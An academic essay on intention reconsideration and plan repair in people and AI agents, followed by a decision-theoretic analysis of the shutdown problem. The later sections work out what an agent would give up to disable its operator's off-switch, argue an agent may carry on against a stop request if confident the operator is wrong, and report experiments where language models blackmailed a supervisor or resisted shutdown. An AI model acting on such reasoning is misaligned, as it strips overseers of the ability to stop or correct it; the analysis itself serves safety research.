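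He justifies these habits at two levels. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires is good enough. Keeping an intention is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have turned out better. Suppose that a theatre-goer hears of a rival concert on 100 evenings. On 80 of them the theatre is still the better choice, on 10 the concert is better by 2, and on the other 10 it is better by 5. Reconsidering reduces the value of the evening by 3 every time.

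| Habit | Times reconsidered | Gain from switching | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reconsider | 100 | 70 | 300 | −230 |
| Reconsider when a favourite composer is on the programme | 11 | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Reconsider only when it is worth it | 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

No real habit could match the last row. With the favourite-composer habit, the theatre-goer reconsiders on eight of the ten evenings when it is worth doing, and needlessly on three others. Bratman would say that the theatre-goer acts reasonably by going to the theatre without reconsidering on the remaining two of those ten evenings.

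Bratman also judges a habit partly by its effect on coordination. People are more willing to make lunch appointments with someone known for keeping them. Someone who expects to stick with a book project has a better reason to make sacrifices for it at the start. These benefits can justify steadier habits than the effort saved on thinking would alone.

### When the agent can see that it should change

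J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism also threatens Bratman's account. According to rule utilitarianism, people should follow the rules that have the best consequences. But someone who cares about a rule only for its consequences may see that breaking it this time would be better, and Smart called following it anyway "rule-worship". The same objection would apply to an agent that kept an intention out of habit even though it could see that it should change its mind.

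Bratman responds by restricting habits to cases where it is not obvious to the agent that reconsidering is worthwhile. When it is obvious, the agent must reconsider unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement.

Edward McClennen, the defender of resolute choice, argued that Bratman's reasoning supports a stronger conclusion. In McClennen's version of Kavka's toxin puzzle, the agent gets a million dollars only if it intends to drink the toxin and will not later abandon that intention. A policy of not reconsidering would win the money. McClennen regards the puzzle as a problem of coordination between the agent's earlier and later selves, and Bratman already accepts that coordination can justify a habit.

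Bratman replies that when the afternoon comes, drinking would obviously be silly, so his account of habits does not apply. McClennen's conclusion requires an unrestricted version of the theory, in which an agent should follow a generally beneficial policy even when it can see that an exception would be better. Bratman seems right that this is a hard position for a reflective person to hold. They would have to think both that the policy matters only for its results and that they should follow it now despite worse results. McClennen can point out that the policy's results include the million. As with the hitchhiker, this is a better argument for having the policy than for drinking once the money is in the bank.

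Bratman nevertheless conjectures that the unrestricted version may suit AI design. A designer can judge a general strategy for when a machine reconsiders its intentions by the strategy's long-run results, then build it in. If a resolute strategy does best, the designer can use it without justifying each act separately. Defenders of McClennen reply that he never held the unrestricted view, and that his approach gives no reason to set different standards for people and machines.

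The conjecture also assumes that only the designer looks for justifications. But an agent built on a language model can write out arguments against its own plan. If its instructions include a rule against reconsidering, it can question that rule too, which makes it more like the reflective person Bratman had in mind. A designer could avoid this by putting the rule in a separate program that controls when the model can replan.

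### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into an outline for a planning machine. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains that a filter in this design discards options that conflict with the machine's existing plans. A "filter override" lets the machine deliberate about some of these options. The override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the machine might as well deliberate about everything. It must also be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would choose, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary.

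The outline gave rise to a family of programs called belief-desire-intention agents. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes the basic loop these agents run. The agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it reconsiders, it generates options, selects its intentions and makes a new plan if the old one no longer serves them. Then it carries out the next action of its plan and starts the loop again.

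These agents can use ordinary expected utility when they deliberate. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) give the example of Phil, a politician who is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives but could run for the Senate. He values a House seat at 200, winning a Senate seat at 300 and losing the Senate race at 100. Running for the Senate has an expected utility of 100 + 200p, where p is his chance of winning, so he should run if p is above one half. He can commission an opinion poll before deciding.

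Phil uses the decision tree to find his best plan, then forms an intention by committing to that plan and dropping the other branches. An act-based agent could do everything he has done so far. If Phil differs from such an agent, it is in when he reconsiders the dropped branches.

### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers have studied this question in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. In Pollack and Ringuette's version, the filter override passes a new hole on to deliberation if it is worth more than the current target by a fixed number of points. Deliberation can also account for distance by dividing a hole's score by the sum of the distance from the agent to the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed.

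Cariani objects that a filter based on points is too closely tied to one task. It can also go wrong within that task. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 60 points that is four steps away, and the hole's single tile is three steps from it. This hole's rating is 60 / (4 + 6) = 6. A new hole then appears that is worth 70 points and is one step away, with its tile two steps from it, so its rating is 70 / (1 + 4) = 14. If the filter requires an improvement of 20 points, the agent never considers the new hole, which is worth only 10 points more, although it would probably switch if it did.

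David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran a simpler test in 1991, in which agents reconsidered their intentions on a schedule. As Cariani describes the study, a cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold agent only after completing its current intention, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

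Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide for itself when to reconsider. They treat deliberation as one of the acts available, which is worth performing if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the time it takes. In their Tileworld, the agent only has to reach a hole to score. It can't know what deliberation will reveal, so it uses a rough test and carries on if

distance to its intended hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

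Suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. With one new hole, the right-hand side is 10, so the agent carries on. With two, it is 5, so the agent reconsiders.

The experiment used a grid 20 squares wide and ran for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. The researchers varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, on a scale from 1 to 80, and made planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

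When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it planned again after every move. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves. So it outscored the bold agent only when planning was quick, which is when Bratman's argument for leaving intentions alone is weakest.

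The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. Bratman's theory might suggest the opposite, because an agent has more reason to avoid deliberation when it takes longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while a slow planner is working, so it needs to replan sooner. But their Tileworld test includes no term for planning time, and the agent reconsiders more often partly because more new holes have appeared. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent should reconsider more often when deliberation takes longer.

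Cariani doubts that the two sides of the test are good estimates of value, since they ignore what the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. The researchers also gave the agent accurate statistics about how its world changed. Cariani proposes instead that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can check with almost no effort. This rule resembles the favourite-composer habit and would carry over to other tasks more easily.

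### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

An agent built on a language model often has to reconsider because part of its plan has failed, for example when an airline cancels a flight or an online service stops accepting the agent's requests. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models the choice between mending the plan, making a new one and giving up the goal. The paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026. Tewari is at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

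The model measures the depth of the damage, d, as the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The three choices are worth

Repair = V − (loss of quality) − (cost of repair) − s × (actions changed)

Replan = V − (cost of replanning) − s × (actions changed)

Abandon = W

V is the value of the best plan available after the disruption, and W is the value of the alternative to continuing. The penalty s for each changed action covers the loss to people or other agents who have relied on the plan, as well as burdens such as having a supervisor approve the changes.

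In Tewari's baseline example, 30 actions remain, V is 40, and replanning costs 3 and changes the equivalent of 24 actions. If d is the damaged share of the plan, repair costs 6d^1.2, lowers the plan's quality by 8d^1.5 and changes the equivalent of 7.5d actions. When half of the plan is damaged, repair therefore costs about 2.6, lowers quality by about 2.8 and changes the equivalent of 3.75 actions.

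| | Repair | Replan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the resulting plan | 37.17 | 40 |
| Cost of producing it | 2.61 | 3 |
| Actions changed | 3.75 | 24 |
| Net value if s = 0 | 34.56 | 37 |
| Net value if s = 0.25 | 33.62 | 31 |

If nobody minds the changes, the agent should replan. If each change imposes a loss of 0.25 on others, it should repair, although the repaired plan is worse than a new one. Replanning and repairing are equally good when this loss, s, is about 0.12. Abandoning is worth 20 or 30 in Tewari's examples, so it is never the best option here.

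More generally, repair is better than replanning (or abandoning) until the damage reaches a certain depth. With these figures, replanning becomes better at a depth of about 0.32 when s is 0 and 0.65 when s is 0.25. How far the damage spreads also depends on the shape of the plan. If one randomly chosen action fails in a chain of 30, where each action depends on the one before, the damage reaches 15.5 actions on average. In five separate chains of six actions each, it reaches only 3.5. An agent whose plan consists of separate chains therefore has less reason to start again.

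Tewari also asks when the agent should measure the damage before choosing. Suppose s is 0 and the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Without checking, the agent does best to replan, which yields 37. If it checks, it can repair the shallow damage, which yields 39.37, and replan after the deep damage, for an average of about 38.18. Checking is therefore worth up to 1.18. If replanning were best at both depths, checking would be worth nothing. This matches Bratman's point that finding a better option may not be worth the effort.

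In a version with repeated disruptions, every revision carries a fixed penalty. The agent should then tolerate small mismatches between its plan and the world, so it may keep following a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan more awkward to run. If the plan becomes awkward enough, the agent should stop patching it and rebuild it.

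When replanning is free and s is 0, a new plan is at least as good as a repaired one, so the agent should replan after every disruption. Only other people's reliance on the old plan can give it a reason not to. In the baseline example, making replanning free raises the value of s at which repair becomes worthwhile from about 0.12 to 0.27. Tewari expects this result to matter more as language models make planning easier, and recommends that developers penalize their agents for each change to a plan.

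This result assumes that replanning always finds the best available plan, but an appendix allows for failure. If the agent abandons the goal when replanning fails, and W is 20, a free planner that fails one time in ten has an effective cost of 0.1 × (40 − 20) = 2. With s at 0, an agent with reliable repairs should then still repair damage up to a depth of about 0.24. "Others" also has to be read broadly enough to include the agent's own other plans. If an agent has arranged its errands around a flight, changing the flight disrupts them just as it would disrupt a colleague's plans, and Bratman counts this kind of coordination among the main purposes of intentions.

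Tewari tested the model numerically, not on working agents. A program checked the results on thousands of randomly generated examples, with about 1.6 million evaluations in the main test, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the results follow from the assumptions, but the program didn't test whether the assumptions fit real agents.

### What happens when travel plans fail

Tewari relies partly on a travel-planning benchmark for evidence about real systems. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems a traveller's request, an accepted itinerary and news that a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. There were 500 cases with one disruption, including 125 that had no solution and called for a refusal. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of these were solvable.

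The replanning system used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a mathematical solver to build a new itinerary, ignoring the old one. The repair system used no language model. It reconstructed the itinerary as a hierarchy of tasks, replaced the part that had failed and moved up to a larger part if the replacement didn't work. In the editing system, a language model added, replaced or deleted individual items. The table shows the results when the replanning and editing systems used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each pair has the figure for one disruption first, then the figure for several.

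| System | Success | Changes per successful revision | Itinerary preserved | Language-model tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 97.0%, 93.0% | 6.6, 9.1 | 65%, 57% | 1,369, 1,594 |
| Repair | 96.8%, 89.0% | 1.0, 2.2 | 93%, 87% | 0, 0 |
| Editing | 87.8%, 67.0% | 1.0, 2.1 | 93%, 86% | 23,469, 67,631 |

With one disruption, replanning and repair differed by one case out of 500. With several, replanning succeeded in 186 cases out of 200 and repair in 178. But replanning did worse than repair when it used either of the other two language models tested. Repair was usually fast, but with several disruptions it reached its 300-second limit in 12 cases.

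These results support Tewari's assumption that repair changes much less of a plan than replanning does, but they fit less well with the idea that small repairs take little computation. For a single disruption, the editing system used about 17 times as many tokens as the replanning system, usually to make one change. If token use were the only other consideration, the only reason to prefer editing would be that the traveller wants to keep the rest of the itinerary.

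The benchmark doesn't measure how much that wish is worth, because the disruptions were synthetic and the researchers counted changes without assigning them a value. Yuan and colleagues also caution that the systems differed in several ways besides how much of the itinerary they could revise. Tewari used judgement to place their results on a chart of the model and did not fit any parameters to them. Another benchmark, *TripTide* (2026), found that language-model planners handled disruptions less well as itineraries grew longer, which is a reason to doubt that replanning will soon be both free and reliable for long tasks.

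### Whether intention comes before planning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a short conference abstract from 2026, challenges the order of events in Bratman's theory. On its reading, Bratman claims that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The objection comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions from their results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It plans by simulating sequences of actions and uses the results to decide what to do.

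An agent like this evaluates means and ends together. In experiments where a first choice affects which options come later, that choice reflects both the later rewards and the chance of reaching them. According to the abstract, this is evidence that the agent plans while still deciding, so an intention can't come before planning.

This is a fair criticism of any theory on which people choose a goal before asking how to reach it, since the value of a first step depends on the later ones, as in the job example. But Bratman can accept that people simulate a good deal before they form an intention. His account of stability requires only that, once he has decided to fly on Sunday, he stops comparing Sunday with Monday and works out how to get to the airport. The experiments show that people look ahead when they choose, but not that they keep comparing all their options afterwards.

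### Whether the cost of thinking explains everything

One could object that all this is act-based evaluation that counts the time and effort of thinking. Reconsidering is itself an act available to the agent now, and Schut and Wooldridge evaluate it as one. Letting down people who relied on a plan is a consequence of changing it. Tewari's agent compares the values of repairing, replanning and abandoning at the moment of choice, and gives the old plan no weight of its own.

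How much repair and replanning differ depends on the planner's objective. The replanning system in the travel benchmark changed so much of the itinerary partly because nothing in its objective favoured keeping it. A planner whose objective penalised each change could start from scratch and still produce an itinerary close to the old one. An agent can therefore preserve most of a plan without being committed to it.

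The objection seems right about what justifies keeping an intention. Bratman himself holds that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires. Under his restricted theory, an agent never has to carry out a plan when reconsidering it would obviously be worthwhile. This also limits how far other people can rely on the agent's plans. A friend who knows that the agent follows this theory can expect them to turn up for lunch despite minor temptations, but not if the agent sees a clearly better option, even after allowing for the friend's disappointment and the damage to the agent's own reputation.

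But the objection doesn't explain how an agent with limited time can use act-based evaluation. To decide whether to reconsider or carry on, the agent has to estimate what reconsidering would bring. Making this estimate takes effort, and so does deciding whether to make it. At some point the agent must respond without working out whether its response is best. It does this when it applies Schut and Wooldridge's test, even though they derive the test from a theory of expected utility. The designer can choose the test for its long-run results, and the agent then applies it without reassessing it each time.

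A designer can use act-based evaluation to choose the test, just as developers can use it to decide how to train an agent. The agent's own acts then conflict with act-based evaluation only if the designer also makes the agent follow a policy when it can see that breaking the policy would be better. Designers would rarely do that to save time, because the agent has already done the thinking by then. A more likely reason is that the policy is beneficial because other people expect the agent to keep to it, as in McClennen's version of the toxin puzzle.

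## How the chance of being stopped changes what is worth starting

An agent can keep to every plan it makes and still leave work unfinished, because its operator may stop it first. In the job that needs preparation, the agent can take a sure 3, or it can lose 2 by preparing and later gain 7 by finishing if conditions are good, which has a probability of 0.8. Let s be its survival probability, the probability that it is still running when the time comes to finish. Then

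EU(prepare) = −2 + s × 0.8 × 7 = −2 + 5.6s

This is more than 3 only if s is above about 0.89. At s = 0.85, preparing is worth 2.76, so the agent should take the 3.

This is the formula for an agent that doubts it will follow through, with s in place of f, but s enters act-based and plan-based evaluation in the same way. Under backward induction, having prepared is worth 0.85 × 5.6 = 4.76, and subtracting the 2 leaves 2.76. Each plan that starts with preparing gains one more chance event, and the best of these plans is also worth 2.76.

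### The value of a handover

The preparation need not go to waste if someone else can take over. Suppose that while preparing, the agent can also write a handover note, a record from which a successor could finish the job. The note costs 0.2. If the operator stops the agent, there is a 0.6 chance that a successor will read the note and see the job through just as the agent would have. The probability that someone is there to finish rises from 0.85 to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94, so

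EU(prepare with a note) = −2 − 0.2 + 5.6 × 0.94 ≈ 3.06

Preparing is now better than taking the 3. Backward induction reaches this result by comparing what happens after a stop. The rest of the job is still worth 0.6 × 5.6 = 3.36 with a note and nothing without one. A 0.15 chance of saving 3.36 is worth about 0.5, which is more than the value given up to write the note. An agent that ranks whole plans puts "prepare, write a note, then finish if conditions are good" first, with the same value of 3.06.

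| Survival probability | Take the 3 | Prepare without a note | Prepare with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2.48 | 2.95 |

The note is worth writing when s is below about 0.94, and preparing with a note is better than taking the sure payoff when s is above about 0.82. This assumes that the agent wants the job done and doesn't mind who does it. For an agent that cared only about finishing the job itself, writing the note would waste 0.2.

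If the operator always gives enough warning for the agent to write the note, the agent can wait until it needs one. It then loses the 0.2 only 15 per cent of the time, and preparing is worth about 3.23. The warning is therefore worth 0.17 to the agent.

Dividing a job into parts that are useful on their own also raises its expected value. Suppose a job takes ten steps and the agent has a 0.85 chance of finishing each one without being stopped. If the job yields 10 only at the end, its expected value is 10 × 0.85¹⁰, or about 1.97. If each completed step instead yields a result worth 1, the expected value is about 4.55.

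### Discounting as a response to risk

The probability of being stopped at the next step, given that the agent is still running, is called the hazard. If the hazard is always h, the agent survives t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, and a reward of u that it can collect only if it is still running at step t is worth

u × (1 − h)ᵗ

This is discounting at a constant rate, which never reverses a ranking, and here it requires no preference for early rewards. Menahem Yaari analysed consumers with uncertain lifetimes along similar lines in 1965. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a creditor, who should set interest according to the chance per unit of time that the borrower will default. In continuous time, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate.

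An agent seldom knows its hazard. It then has to average the survival curves for all the rates it thinks possible, weighting each by its credence. The average falls more and more slowly, because agents with high hazards tend to stop early and those that last tend to have low ones. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Sozou showed that such an average can produce hyperbolic discounting exactly. For example, suppose the agent's credences about λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, whose density is 10e^(−10λ). Then

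P(survive to t) = ∫₀^∞ 10e^(−10λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 10 / (10 + t) = 1 / (1 + 0.1t)

This formula has the same form as the one in the discussion of changing preferences, which led an agent to abandon a larger, later reward. Whether the agent reverses its choice here depends on what it does as time passes. Suppose it can have a reward of 10 at step 10 or a reward of 13 at step 15.

| When the agent compares them | 10 at step 10 | 13 at step 15 |
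|---|---|---|
| At step 0 | 10 / 2 = 5 | 13 / 2.5 = 5.2 |
| At step 10, after updating on its survival | 10 | 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 |
| At step 10, after restarting its clock | 10 | 13 / 1.5 ≈ 8.67 |

At step 0 the later reward is slightly better. By the time an agent reaches step 10, its expected hazard rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, because a high rate would probably have stopped it by then. Its probability of lasting another five steps is (1 / 2.5) / (1 / 2) = 0.8, so it keeps to the later reward. An agent that restarts its clock applies the original formula at every step as though it had just begun running, so it prefers the earlier reward from step 4 onwards.

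An unknown risk can produce hyperbolic discounting without making the agent inconsistent. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account does not include impatience. In that account, the value of a delayed reward is its expected value, and a steeper curve means that the agent sees more risk. One could therefore distinguish risk from impatience by checking whether an agent becomes more willing to wait the longer it has been running.

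Restarting the clock is sometimes correct. If the operator sets new conditions for every session, surviving the last session may reveal little about this one. But the agent should then restart only when a new session begins. An agent that has lost its record of earlier steps might restart by mistake.

Longer jobs also become worth starting once an agent has run for long enough. Suppose the agent has to wait two steps between preparing and finishing. With the credences above, a new agent has a 10/12 (0.83) chance of lasting that long, which is below the 0.89 it needs. After running for ten steps, it has a 20/22 (0.91) chance, so it should prepare.

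### When to hand in work that is still improving

Suppose a job is worth t if an agent hands it in at step t. If there were no risk of being stopped, waiting another step would always be better. But if the agent has a 0.85 chance of getting through each step without being stopped, and gets nothing if the operator stops it before it hands the job in, a plan to hand it in at step t has an expected value of t × 0.85ᵗ. That is 2.22 at step 5, 2.26 at step 6 and 2.24 at step 7, so the best plan is to hand the job in at step 6.

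An agent that considers only its next act also stops at step 6 because of the risk, even though nobody set a deadline. At step 5, waiting one more step is worth 0.85 × 6 = 5.1, which is more than 5. At step 6, it is worth 0.85 × 7 = 5.95, which is less than 6.

With the unknown hazard from the previous example, there is no deadline. A plan to hand the job in at step t is now worth t / (1 + 0.1t), which rises towards 10 but never reaches it. At every step the agent learns that its hazard is probably lower than it thought, and waiting one more step again looks better, by 10 / (11 + t). An agent that always waited when waiting looked better would never hand anything in. Ranking whole plans would not help either, because no plan is best. The proof that the two methods agree required a finite tree, and this tree has no last step from which backward induction could start. A small penalty for waiting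 is enough to create a best plan. For example, if the agent loses 0.6 for each further step it waits, it should hand the job in at step 6.

### What the agent would pay to keep running

So far the agent has been unable to affect the risk. Now suppose it can remove the risk, for example by disabling the operator's off-switch, but must give up some value to do so. With s at 0.85, the most it would give up depends on how far it has got.

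| Situation | Value of what lies ahead, with the risk | Without the risk | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparing, with no note possible | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| After preparing, without a note | 4.76 | 5.6 | 0.84 |
| After preparing and writing a note | 5.26 | 5.6 | 0.34 |

Once the agent has prepared, it can no longer fall back on the sure 3, so it has a stronger reason to avoid shutdown until the work is finished. A handover weakens that reason. If q is the chance that a successor finishes the job, removing the risk of shutdown is worth 5.6 × (1 − s) × (1 − q) to the agent, which is zero when the successor is certain to finish. If the successor would do the job better, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped.

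Act-based and plan-based evaluation also agree about disabling the switch. Disabling it is an act available now, and "prepare, disable the switch, then finish if conditions are good" is a plan like any other. If the loss from disabling the switch is less than 0.6, that plan is better than taking the 3.

The agent will disable the switch only if its reasons not to, including any dislike of disobeying, add up to less than 0.84. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent can be unlikely to pursue something even when it would help the agent reach a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that put a value of −1 on disobeying its operator would likewise leave the switch alone in this example. But the limit grows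 with the payoffs from the work. If they were all a hundred times larger, the limit would be 84, and a value of −1 on disobeying would no longer stop the agent.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He regards this as a problem for "constructive decision theory", his term for the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build them.

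His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. At first these options affect only the probability that someone presses the button. Suppose the agent in the example has prepared without writing a note. Leaving the button alone gives a 0.15 chance of shutdown and is worth 4.76. If interfering would reduce that chance to 0.05, it is worth 0.95 × 5.6 = 5.32, so the agent interferes.

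Thornley's first theorem generalises this result beyond agents that maximise expected utility. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent always wants a better chance of what it prefers and does not mind the act of interfering. Any such agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and will try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers to stop.

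The second theorem concerns how often an agent will prefer a short run to a long one, or the reverse. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer, both in short runs and in long ones. Suppose each kind of run can yield from 0 to 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run, because every other long run is better or worse than that one. So it can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs. An agent selective enough to be useful will therefore usually care whether it gets a short run or a long one.

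According to the third theorem, a patient agent will sometimes make a sacrifice now to influence whether it is shut down later. Suppose an agent is patient enough to prefer 5 now and 8 later to 6 now and 6 later. If it also prefers 6 now and 6 later to 6 now followed by shutdown, transitivity implies that it prefers 5 now and 8 later to 6 now followed by shutdown. It will therefore give up 1 unit now to avoid being shut down later. An agent that prefers the shutdown will in some cases make a sacrifice to bring it about. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent has to be patient to be useful.

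One assumption of the first theorem is that the agent uses backward induction, which involves predicting its own next choice. Thornley doubts that giving this up would help, because an agent without it "wouldn't think even one timestep ahead" and could hardly be useful. This seems to overlook plan-based agents, which think ahead by choosing their later acts instead of predicting them. But dropping the assumption doesn't avoid the result, because if a plan-based agent prefers to keep running, its best available plan still includes interfering with the button.

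### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a full sequence of the agent's situations and acts, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent with these preferences prefers making two paperclips before a shutdown at step 5 to making only one by then. It has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that ends at step 6.

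In practice, nearly every act leaves some chance of the agent being stopped at any given time, so the agent has to choose between lotteries over how long it will run. Thornley compares the agent to someone in an ice-cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. Someone with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

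He illustrates it with an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| Option | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and allows the shutdown, because resisting would result in one fewer paperclip at every length.

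Neutrality does not rank two options when one is better for short trajectories and the other for long ones, as with most investments. Thornley adds conditions that make the agent sum the expected utilities for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. The designers can give some lengths more weight by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable lotteries. The agent then acts as if its probabilities of surviving were fixed, whatever it did.

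Suppose the designers of the agent with the prepared job weight the outcomes as if its survival probability were 0.9. The agent will prepare, as the table for the handover shows. It won't accept a loss of even 0.01 to disable the switch, because it would be worse off by that amount whether or not the operator stops it. But if its preferences take account of what a successor does after the shutdown, it will write the note, because the note makes a short trajectory much better and a long one only slightly worse. An agent of this kind can therefore prepare for being stopped without trying to avoid it.

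Because the weights are fixed, the agent can choose the worse option when the chance of a stop changes. If the operator announces a 0.5 chance of a stop before the agent can finish, preparing with a note is worth only 2.28, and the agent should take the 3. But it still values preparing at 3.18, so it prepares. Thornley faults some rival proposals because their agents would make long-term investments even when they were very likely to be shut down first. His own agents seem to have a milder version of the same fault.

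### The tax-dodger's argument

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that either way he will be better off not having paid. He forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise weighs its options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown, and ignores how its choice affects that length.

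Thornley anticipated this objection. In a similar case, a shady character asks a driver for 10 dollars to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the driver prefers paying and finding the windscreen intact to not paying and finding it smashed. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long trajectory over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

Thornley is right about the agent, but its users may care how long it runs. In his own example, an agent can earn its user 1 dollar legally or steal 2. If it steals, someone will almost certainly shut it down. If it isn't shut down, it will go on to earn another 100. Working is worth about 100 dollars to the user on average, and stealing about 3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether the agent runs for a short time or a long one. Thornley replies that this agent will at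 least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to avoid theft. That is a good reply when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

Thorstad concludes that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance accepted for the sake of safety. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. He thinks Thornley's theorems leave this open, because they describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Such an agent might prefer to carry on but still stop when asked, just as Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want should also take a request to stop as a sign that carrying on could have bad results.

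For example, suppose the agent has prepared and found that conditions are good, so finishing seems worth 7. The operator then tells it to stop. If the operator has spotted a real danger, finishing would be worth −20. The agent should therefore stop if its credence that the operator is right exceeds 7/27, or about 0.26. It needs no special preference about shutdown to reach this conclusion. But it will carry on if it is confident that the operator is mistaken, or if it thinks the operator only wants to save money, an aim the agent does not share.

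*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this kind of deference as a game between a person and a machine that is trying to satisfy the person's preferences. The paper proves that the machine will always remain under the person's supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person makes mistakes, the machine will remain under supervision only if it takes into account its uncertainty about their preferences. So deference based on information is least reliable when the machine is certain about what the person prefers.

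### Resolute choice and shutdown

Neutral agents violate the independence axiom, so a plan can be best for them beforehand even though they will not want to carry it out later. In Thornley's example, an agent has earned 2 dollars before the third step, and a coin toss determines what happens from then on. If the coin lands one way, the agent will earn nothing at the third step and be shut down at the fourth. If it lands the other way, the agent could earn 3 dollars at the third step, but someone will probably shut it down first.

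Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good. This leaves the agent's earnings in the shorter trajectories at 2 dollars, but raises its average earnings in the longer ones from 2.50 to about 3.33, because a larger share of them now follow good news. So if the robot costs little enough, the agent will build it. Without the robot, the agent won't resist after hearing good news, because by then resisting would cost it something at each trajectory length and bring it nothing it values.

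Thornley argues that this is unlikely to cause serious trouble, because the agent must be able to bind itself and doing so uses resources. But a resolute agent doesn't need a robot to bind it. It can plan before the toss to resist if the news is good, and then carry out the plan even though it no longer prefers to. If resisting takes few resources, this plan is better than planning to allow shutdown whatever the news. A neutral agent is therefore safer if it chooses one act at a time. Resolute choice would undo the property the designers wanted here, whereas in most of the earlier cases it seemed at worst unnecessary or unjustified.

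### What language models do when shutdown is coming

Experiments on language models have mostly tested whether they resist shutdown. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In a study that Thorstad examines in more detail, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

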